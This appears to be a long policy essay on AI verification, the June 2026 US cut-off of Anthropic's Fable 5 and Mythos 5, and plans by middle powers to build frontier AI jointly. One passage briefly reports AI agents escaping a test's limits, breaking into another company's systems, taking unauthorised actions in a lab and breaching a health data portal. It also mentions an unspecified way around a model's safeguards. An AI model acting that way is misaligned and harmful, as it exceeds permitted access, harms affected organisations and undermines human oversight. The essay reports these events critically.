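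Smaller sites are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. The limit comes from a single study, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site usually needs cooling towers, which stand out because buildings that small rarely have them. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than the software, but Koopmanschap and Barten also think that a determined government might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

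Satellites could help a great deal to enforce a loose limit on training computation but hardly at all to enforce a strict one, because a hidden cluster could reach a strict limit much sooner. The proposals reviewed would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 would need about eight years to reach the highest limit and less than three days to reach the lowest. Even 100 chips in a container could reach the lowest in under ten months. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to produce the same dangerous ability, so the limit would have to become stricter over time.

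Tracking new chips from the factory is easier than finding old ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If factory monitoring started soon, hidden chips would at least become obsolete. Governments that wait will have more untracked chips to find.

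Inspectors who know where a data centre is still have to find out what it is doing. They might learn enough from measurements alone, as inspectors did at Brazil's enrichment plant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes devices that would record the data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use. Trusted computers would then rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results matched, without revealing the model to the inspectors. The paper also describes security features inside the chips and three methods that rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

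Much of this technology does not exist yet. According to the paper, states could probably get around the technical methods unless substantial further research improves them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin much sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments building AI data centres now should keep them separate from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would see less that is secret. This would make a later agreement easier for a government with a sovereign AI programme to accept, because its generals would have a good argument for refusing if the chips were on a military base.

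### Tracing weights and algorithms

Inspectors have no comparable way to find a copy of a model's weights. A drive in a safe uses no electricity and gives off no heat. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds the declared copy does not learn whether others exist. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, because a kilogram of plutonium moved to a secret site is missing from the declared one.

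Algorithms are even harder to trace. A better training method can be a few pages of mathematics, or something an engineer remembers and takes to a new job. A state could agree to destroy a data centre or a set of weights, and could prove that it had destroyed the data centre, but it could not make its researchers forget the methods they know.

Running a model is easier to detect than storing one. A government that wanted to serve millions of people from a forbidden copy would need a large data centre, which inspectors might find. They would be much less likely to notice a small team using the copy to look for weaknesses in computer networks.

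*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the most promising way to monitor every use of a model is to keep its weights in a few secure, monitored locations, protected against both insiders and outside thieves. This conflicts with the main attraction of a joint model, which is that every partner can take a copy home. Keeping the weights at one site lets the host country cut off the other partners, but if every partner takes a copy, none can be sure what the others are doing with theirs.

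A compromise would put one monitored site in each partner country. Every partner could then keep running the model after a dispute, and inspectors would have a short list of places to visit. But a government that expelled the inspectors would still have the weights. Inspections could reveal a violation but not reverse it, so partners would need to agree beforehand on how to respond.

### Who would do the inspecting

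Past treaties offer some guidance on who should inspect. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used a database at Uppsala University to study 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for two-state treaties.

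Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. But only two-state treaties protected a country's right to monitor the other with its own satellites and other surveillance. They contained all ten clauses against interfering with such surveillance and all seven bans on concealment.

The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best-known example of mutual inspection. For 13 years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Counting AI chips as they leave a factory would be similar, but the most important factories belong to a company in Taiwan rather than to either of the main rivals.

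The Uppsala numbers describe what negotiators wrote, not how well it worked. A treaty with many members may use an institution because hundreds of mutual inspections would be unmanageable, or because its subject was less sensitive in the first place. The study came out of a two-day research event and sets aside whether an AI treaty is politically possible. It also lists three ways in which AI is harder to inspect than weapons:

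- Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.
- Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
- The procedures for chemical weapons have lasted since 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are usually reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would also prevent governments from settling suspicions quietly, so members would give up more sovereignty than under most of the older systems. They would give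 up still more because the procedures would be constantly revised, which means governments would be agreeing to procedures they had not yet seen.

### What rivals could work on together

Rivals that would not build a model together might still cooperate on safety research, but some of that research also makes AI more capable. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and the locks did not make Soviet bombs more powerful. Training a chatbot on human feedback, by contrast, makes it both safer and more useful.

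Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four dangers of such cooperation. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They then judged how serious these dangers were in four areas of research:

| Area | Main dangers | Judgement |
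|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Exposing details of chips and data centres; hidden flaws that let a partner cheat | Easier to share |
| Common protocols and best practices | Countries using standards to favour their own companies | Easier to share |
| Shared computers and software | Use in building more capable models; sabotage | Harder to share |
| Tests of what models can do | Techniques that also improve performance; secrets about weapons or computer networks | Harder to share |

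The risks within each area depend on the details. Testing whether a model gives false or biased answers reveals little, but testing whether it can attack a power grid may require knowledge of the grid's weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make it harder for either side to hide one.

These are expert judgements about risk, not based on measurement, and the paper does not compare the benefits of the four areas. It is still encouraging that the paper finds verification to be one of the easier areas, because many of the tools for inspecting data centres have yet to be built. Governments could develop and test these tools together before deciding whether to allow their use on their own territory. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in their Joint Verification Experiment, when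 they worked together on ways to check limits on nuclear tests.

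## The American withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the United States cut the rest of the world off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although most of the governments affected had done nothing to cause it. By contrast, it had refused supercomputers to France and India because of those countries' own nuclear programmes. The 2026 episode is therefore a kind of natural experiment, in which people's circumstances change for reasons unrelated to what a researcher wants to study. If losing access to foreign AI makes governments build alone or refuse safety rules, some sign of that should appear in the weeks that followed.

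### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations, to help them defend computer networks.

Anthropic received an export control order from the US government at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

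The government had learned of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards and feared that hostile actors would exploit it. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same things, though it had a commercial interest in saying so. Bracy recounts in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a White House official told Politico the order was a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

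This was a dispute between the American government and an American company. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that officials may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone, and used export controls because they were the tool available. If so, the controls were not aimed at foreign governments.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

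The terms left the US government in control. In a letter seen by Reuters, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised American officials, but not foreign governments, earlier access to its most capable models so they could test them before release.

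By then Washington had restricted another model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. In July, CNBC reported that the government would also have to approve the lists of partners allowed to use both companies' frontier models. A White House official called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Governments whose countries regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July therefore had little reason to think they were safe from another cut-off.

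### A small loss and a large fright

The withdrawal did little immediate damage. AI Frontiers points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had comparable capabilities, and open models remained available throughout, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their public services. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals in Britain had been piloting Fable 5, but it had been out for only three days, so those pilots cannot have got far.

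Network defence was the main exception. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the European Union negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, in early June. The order came shortly afterwards.

Governments were therefore reacting mainly to what might happen next time. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Oxford professor Sandra Wachter described the dependence as something Europeans had "always known, but never really felt". That suggests the order made a known fact more vivid, which is roughly what sovereignty framing is supposed to do. But governments also learned from the order that Washington would cut off its allies without warning. A government could reasonably change its plans for that reason alone, however its ministers framed the issue.

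### What leaders said and what they paid for

The clearest new funding came from France, where the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced an additional €655 million of investment in AI on 16 June. He said that France should not depend on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). The order probably influenced his speech more than the amount, because four days is very little time to put together such a large package and he was speaking on the eve of VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris.

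A larger French figure is even weaker evidence. On 19 June the finance ministry announced €13 billion for French and European technology companies. Reuters' *France mobilises €13 billion for tech sovereignty funding push* (2026) reports that the money came from institutional investors, under the third phase of a scheme that had been raising funds since 2020.

President Emmanuel Macron was open to cooperation despite the spending announcements. At the Group of Seven (G7) summit of rich democracies in Evian on 17 June, he called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist". He urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and wanted the democracies' security agencies to work together. Newsday (2026) describes his promise of more French funding as an insurance policy in case international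 cooperation broke down.

Macron also wanted access. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks on releasing the most advanced models through "trusted partners". The G7 leaders discussed such a scheme but disclosed few details, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency in 2027, went further and wanted France to treat AI as part of its sovereignty, as it had treated nuclear power.

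The European Commission accepted that serious AI risks could justify restrictions, but objected to any that discriminated against trusted partners. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also called the episode further proof that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The EU had been about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which made the order more awkward for those who favoured close ties with Washington. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) notes that European governments still disagreed about how much to spend on becoming less dependent.

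The Commission proposed its main sovereignty laws, including the Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June, nine days before the order. Its action plan on cybersecurity and AI followed in July. The German Marshall Fund describes the plan's aims as better European evaluation of AI systems and structured ways to get secure access to advanced ones. Those aims have more to do with using foreign models safely than with replacing them. The plan may well have been in preparation before June, though, since the EU was already negotiating for access to Mythos 5.

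Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, blamed "over-reliance" and said that nobody had done anything wrong. In his view, the mistake would be to accept the situation and fail to "build out and diversify". Building out and diversifying was already Canadian policy. Bracy quotes a national AI strategy, published shortly before the order, that promised both to strengthen sovereignty and to form new alliances among like-minded countries. Diversifying among several suppliers does not require a country to build alone, and is arguably the opposite of doing so.

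In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders, a leader of the nationalist right, joined the calls for AI sovereignty. Members of parliament asked the government whether Dutch and other European users had lost access solely because of an American decision, with no European say or right of appeal. On 31 August, two months after the models returned, Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for economic affairs, answered yes and added that users everywhere had lost access.

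Sir Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying for a British exemption, but a source said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI. The government had already announced this money, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, arguing that Britain could train its own model for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. The minister promised only to raise the idea with the department.

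The refusal did not change the government's position. On 8 July Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that Britain was not trying to spend "a huge amount of public money" on a frontier language model. In evidence published in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he set out a plan to obtain enough foreign chips, buy them from more suppliers and build at home only where Britain was strong. The aim was to gain leverage by ensuring that other countries needed something from Britain too.

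France has Mistral, a company that can use funding to build frontier models, while Britain has no comparable developer. This may explain their different responses better than any difference in how much their leaders care about independence. Both governments mostly treated the order as a new argument for their existing policies.

### The Stanford and Carnegie memo

Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held a workshop on sovereign AI on the day the G7 leaders discussed AI in Evian. Stanford's memo from the workshop, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, concludes that sovereignty debates in middle powers and emerging economies rarely deal with catastrophic risks that countries share, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or agents acting outside human control. Governments there worry more about dependence, foreign companies extracting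 value from their data and markets, and subordination to a great power.

According to the memo, the June order strengthened the case for sovereignty. The international reaction focused mainly on an American "kill switch" rather than on dangerous capabilities, which were the official reason for the order.

European politicians' statements mostly fit that description, but the leaders at Evian did discuss risk. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, told the Associated Press that there had been several proposals for joint rules and that "the consensus was we need something". That is a minimal consensus, and Gomez has a commercial interest in promoting his company. Still, Macron and the Commission objected to a restriction that one country had imposed alone, and neither argued that frontier models needed no restrictions.

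The memo summarises the views of experts at a workshop held five days after the order. It draws on no interviews with ministers or counts of speeches, so it is better evidence of what specialists noticed than of how governments set their priorities. Even if the memo is right, a government that pays little attention to a shared danger has not refused to cooperate on it, because it may never have considered an offer.

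The memo does suggest what an offer might look like. Many countries could manage with cheaper or open models for most purposes but would still want frontier AI for a few demanding tasks. The United States could guarantee them access in return for safety and security commitments, much like Frazier's exchange of technology for transparency. The workshop identified three obstacles:

- Other governments do not currently trust American guarantees.
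- Countries without scarce minerals, cheap energy, valuable data or a large market have little to bargain with.
- Commitments about catastrophic risk mean little to governments more worried about jobs and development.

The June order made the first obstacle worse, because an access guarantee is worth much less from a government that has just shown it can end access in an evening. It also gave other countries more reason to want one. The memo does not establish which effect is larger, and the answer may depend on whether Washington would accept limits on its own power to end partners' access.

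### British testers and the American review

The order also matters for safety research, because governments need access to a model to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, evaluates frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In April 2026 it reported that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI also tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June.

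Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made the model available only to American organisations. He added that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

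On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not previously stopped the institute from testing models before release.

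In October Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that the announcement did not name every model, and that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so evaluating Gemini does not show that the institute had obtained Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident about future testing but careful about how long it would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology," he said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

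Britain had the staff, money and willingness to do safety work, but a foreign government could still delay that work. This complicates the idea that independence conflicts with cooperation on safety. A country that depends on foreign developers for access to models may have no test results to share, even if it is willing to share them.

The withdrawal doesn't show that Britain needs its own frontier model, because British testers would still need permission to examine Mythos. A British developer might help indirectly by giving Washington a reason to exchange access to American models for access to British ones. An agreement entitling the institute to test American models would be a more direct remedy, but the United States would have to give up some control to sign it. Britain, the dependent country, wanted more international cooperation here, and the American wish for control was the obstacle.

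Britain continued to support shared international rules in public after the setback. At the United Nations General Assembly in September, Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister, called for a "single set of global principles and standards" and a leading role for the institute. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Burnham's proposal suited British interests, since Britain would do much of the testing and has few frontier developers to restrain. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that being cut off makes a government retreat from shared rules.

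### Separating the order from everything else

The withdrawal is a weak natural experiment because every foreign government lost access on the same evening, leaving none unaffected for comparison. Researchers can only compare what governments did before the order with what they did after it, and many of the relevant decisions came before the order. European distrust of American technology had been growing since Trump threatened Greenland and imposed tariffs, and Nolan reports that the European Parliament had already replaced Google with a French search engine. A chart of sovereign AI announcements would show them rising after 12 June, but they had already been rising for some time.

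Later events make comparison harder still. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into another company's systems. Britain's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister for an update on the incident in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In August the British testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. On 23 September Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June. OpenAI and Anthropic also warned the UN Security Council about increasingly powerful AI and urged governments to work together, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

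These incidents probably pushed governments towards safety rules, while the June order pushed them towards independence. The Stanford and Carnegie memo had suggested that harm across borders might bring national interests closer to shared safety. A government that signed the September Call for Control may have been thinking of the order, the rogue agents, the warnings or all three, so the signatures cannot show how the order alone affected willingness to cooperate. Britain's position in September is hard to interpret for the same reason, and because the country had changed prime minister over the summer.

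The cleanest evidence comes from the few weeks between 12 June and the July incident, when the order clearly gave politicians a stronger argument for national AI and may have brought forward some French spending. It did not make governments give up on building or buying together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, and Macron spent the summit asking for shared access. However, these requests came from countries that stood to gain and did not have to give anything up to make them.

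The same weeks provide almost no evidence about whether governments would accept international safety rules, because nobody asked France or Canada to admit inspectors or limit training. The trusted-partner scheme could have tested this if the United States had required partners to accept outside checks on their own AI in exchange for access.

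## Proposals and attempts to build frontier AI jointly

Researchers were drafting plans for joint frontier AI well before the June order, and most of the plans treat national independence as a reason to collaborate. In a 2025 blueprint from a group led from Oxford, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a middle power that relies on American or Chinese AI can be cut off by its supplier, while one that limits its use of AI to avoid that risk falls behind countries that don't. They argue that building a national model would not solve the problem, because no middle power can afford to build frontier models generation after generation.

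In this argument, sovereignty belongs to the group. Each member accepts some control by its partners to escape greater control by the United States or China, much as France and Germany meant to do with their joint fighter jet. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the terms, which differ a lot between plans.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written within days of the June order, tries to give a realistic estimate of the cost of reaching the frontier. *Project Tapestry* (AI Alliance, 2026) describes the only one of the four plans that has begun, an attempt by a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations to train models across several countries.

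| Plan | Who pays | Who governs | Who holds the weights | What happens to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Members, in money, computing, data or staff | Governments oversee an appointed leadership | Founders would decide; the working assumption is licensing | No terms set |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | The EU, governments and companies | National representatives, with votes partly weighted by contribution | Anyone, licensed firms or only the institution, depending on the danger | Rules for expulsion, none for leaving |
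| Leicht | Mostly governments | Company-style leadership, with a "czar" for each country | The jointly owned company | Loses much of what it put in |
| Project Tapestry | Participants supply data and computing; other funding is unsettled | A board of major contributors | Every participant | Keeps its own version |

### The price of reaching the frontier

Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost of CERN for AI at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. Leicht's estimate is $500 billion over four years, roughly ten times as much per year. Part of the difference is timing, since frontier costs rose quickly between early 2025 and June 2026, but Leicht also counts items that the earlier plan leaves out.

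The largest item is about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power and cost $275 billion to $300 billion with their data centres. Staff would cost another $65 billion, including about $350 million each for seven founders. Leicht sets aside $80 billion for what he calls "a package of bribes", such as electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres, to keep voters' support. Smaller sums would pay for rented computing, energy and foreign AI agents to write code until the project had its own.

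Leicht says the chip figures might be off by a lot and claims only the right order of magnitude. The $25 billion he allows for buying roughly half of the middle powers' AI companies already looks too low. By September 2026 investors valued Mistral alone at more than €21 billion, according to Marchandon in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*.

Abecassis and colleagues hope that good ideas can replace some of the money, and cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France as developers that came fairly close to the frontier while spending much less. Leicht replies that the low costs often cited for Chinese models cover only the final training run and leave out failed experiments, the computing used by a laboratory's own AI agents, and the increasingly expensive training that follows the main run. He seems right about a programme that aims to match the best models. Existing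 computing would certainly not be enough. In the October 2025 records that Abecassis and colleagues use, the G7 countries other than the United States had large clusters equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1.08 million in the United States.

Abecassis and colleagues think a joint programme would produce trained engineers, good data and bargaining power even if it fell short of the frontier. Leicht thinks such a programme would be pointless, because a model some months behind would be no substitute if Washington restricted access to frontier models, and importing them would be cheaper if it didn't.

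This dilemma is too simple, as Leicht partly concedes. He accepts that companies slightly behind the frontier weaken American bargaining power and provide secure access for work that does not need the best model. A country that lost access for a few weeks, as many did in June, would also benefit from a second-best model.

### Who decides

Petropoulos and colleagues worry that governments would steer work towards their own companies, a practice that raised the cost of joint weapons. They propose that national representatives set strategy and approve major steps, usually by a weighted supermajority, while an executive director runs the institution. Sensitive work would take place at one secure site. Less sensitive research could go to universities and companies across Europe, so that more members would host some of the work.

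Membership would have tiers. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would get only lower-security research and products. Petropoulos and colleagues want Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, alongside the EU and its close partners in the European Economic Area.

Leicht proposes copying the structure of existing frontier companies, because no other kind of organisation has built a frontier model. The project would buy firms such as Mistral and Cohere and absorb their teams, and the companies themselves would cease to exist. That would avoid a quarrel like the one between Dassault and Airbus, but France would have to give up Mistral, its national champion. Each government would also appoint a senior official, or "czar", to tell the project what it must not do and to tell the government when its demands were slowing the work.

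### Holding a copy

Petropoulos and colleagues would limit copying of the weights as models became more dangerous. CERN for AI would publish its early models, license riskier ones to vetted firms, and run the most dangerous ones itself and sell access. For the models that mattered most to its independence, a member government would then be a customer of an institution it partly owned.

In Project Tapestry, by contrast, participants receive a shared base model, train it further on their own data and send back the changes to the weights, but not the data. The project merges these changes into a new base, and each participant keeps full control of its own version. Christopher Nguyễn, the chief architect, calls the principle "anti-capture", by which he means that nobody should lose what they helped to build because somebody else changed strategy. According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry ·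 Workshop Report* (2026), safety work can also happen locally, which leaves the safeguards to each participant.

The first tests, completed by September 2026, linked four sites in India, Australia and the United States. With the same total amount of training, halving the number of model merges made the result about a third worse, so distant partners need to combine their models often. The Indian site, which had more computing power than the Australian one, finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates, so unequal partners may learn little from each other.

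Training on culturally specific data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. This matters for safety because a government that adapted a shared model to its own values could easily take the changed survey answers as evidence that the model would behave differently.

The AI Alliance plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and, if it finds the money and chips, to attempt a frontier-scale model no earlier than summer 2027. Tapestry is so far a test of whether institutions can train a model together, and provides little evidence about whether they could reach the frontier.

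### Leaving under American pressure

Leicht mainly doubts whether a coalition would hold. The United States could offer one member large data centre investments and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. He thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea are unlikely to be reliable members because they depend on American security guarantees. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, although even they might defect.

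His remedy is to deter members from leaving. They would commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start and could not withdraw their investment early. This is the opposite of an exit clause, so a government worried about its independence might find it easier to join a safety treaty than to build a model with its allies.

The project would also need American chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials if Washington stopped the sales. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against using these supplies as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It instead recommends diversifying suppliers and stockpiling chips. It also proposes a less ambitious project, in which middle powers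 would share large training runs and computing but concentrate on uses such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who controls the system.

Even a joint programme of allies might provoke Washington. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, which said that members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The likely target was China's new AI cooperation organisation, and the letter may never have been sent, but its wording could also cover a joint programme of allies. The EU had joined Pax Silica in late June, weeks after the United States cut off Fable 5.

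Leicht invites readers to treat the plan either as a proposal or as proof that it could never work. He leans towards the second reading: "In the real world, none of this will happen."

### What governments have paid for

No group of governments appears to have funded a joint frontier model by late 2026. The nearest thing is the EU's programme of AI gigafactories. On 30 July the Commission invited bids for up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU, and a target of at least €20 billion from private investors. Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each, as originally planned, would have 700,000 in total, less than a quarter of Leicht's figure. The programme pays for chips rather than a common model, and Brookings reports that member states still compete over who will host the gigafactories and whose company will lead.

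Companies have gone further than governments. Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany announced a merger in April 2026, with both governments' support, and signed a final agreement in September, subject to regulators' approval. The company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, is investing €500 million and will supply computing capacity. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose* quotes Christian Müller, who runs Schwarz's technology division, as saying that digital sovereignty is "not about going it alone".

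The merger is weak evidence that countries will share frontier development. Marchandon notes that Aleph Alpha had already stepped back from building frontier models, so Germany did not have to give up a competing programme. Cohere has also struggled to keep pace with the leading American companies, according to *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026).

In October Canada announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, alongside private investors that include Nvidia. According to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*, the company committed to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada, put at least C$1.7 billion into computing by 2030, keep its Canadian headquarters and incorporation, and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Canada was not waiting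 for others to decide the future of AI, and in the same speech praised the merger as an example of what Canada and Europe can build together. He evidently saw no conflict between these positions, but Canada's conditions would make it harder to absorb Cohere into a joint company like Leicht's.

Switzerland kept control of developing its model, Apertus, but lets other countries use it. Its public universities and national supercomputing centre released Apertus as an open model in September 2025, so other countries don't have to negotiate over votes or costs. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Antoine Bosselut, who worked on Apertus, told the Tapestry workshop that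 a coalition needs a reason to exist beyond producing another model.

Tapestry has some government support. India's publicly funded BharatGen project helped run the first tests, and the country's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Sood, called the work "collaborative, self-reliant innovation" in a statement published by the AI Alliance (2026). In September, Vietnamese leaders said they intended to collaborate. Neither government has had to give up control of its own model, which may be why a joint project can be described as self-reliant.

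### Access deals, open models and latency

Leicht still considers assured access to American models the best strategy for now. Middle powers would adopt AI quickly, attract American investment and make their industries useful to American developers, so that a cut-off would hurt both sides. This costs far less than $500 billion. But he writes that no economic interdependence truly binds the current American administration. An access agreement would be worth more if the model ran in the buyer's data centre, though the developer would then have to trust the buyer to protect the weights.

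Countries can use open models without such an agreement. Brookings points out that Chinese open models near the frontier are available at very low cost, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) suggest in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* that Europe use foreign AI in normal times but keep the ability to produce a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They call this "AI latency", by analogy with countries such as Japan that could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but have not done so.

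A group of willing countries would prepare by repeatedly adapting open models, as Singapore's SEA-LION programme does, and by investing in shared computing, data and engineers. Public bodies would practise switching between AI models. Governments would also agree in advance what counts as a crisis, under an AI equivalent of NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

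The practice in switching would have helped in June 2026. The reserve capacity probably would not have, because Fable 5 came back after nineteen days, which is too short a time to train a replacement. In a longer crisis, the US government might also restrict chips, so Europe would need to own enough of them already. If the frontier matters as much as Leicht fears, a "good enough" replacement may not be sufficient.

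Latency has an advantage for safety agreements that Ward-Jackson and McBride do not discuss. Japan accepts IAEA inspections of its civilian nuclear industry while keeping the skills and materials that make it a latent nuclear power. A country could likewise promise not to train a frontier model and let inspectors check, while keeping the chips and engineers that make it feel secure. Other countries would still have to worry about how quickly that country could break its promise.

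### Whether a joint programme would be safer

Joint development would reduce the number of frontier programmes only if the partners would otherwise have reached the frontier separately. Its advocates start from the claim that the partners could not do so. If they are right, a successful joint programme would add a competitor, and Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to leave less room for a pause.

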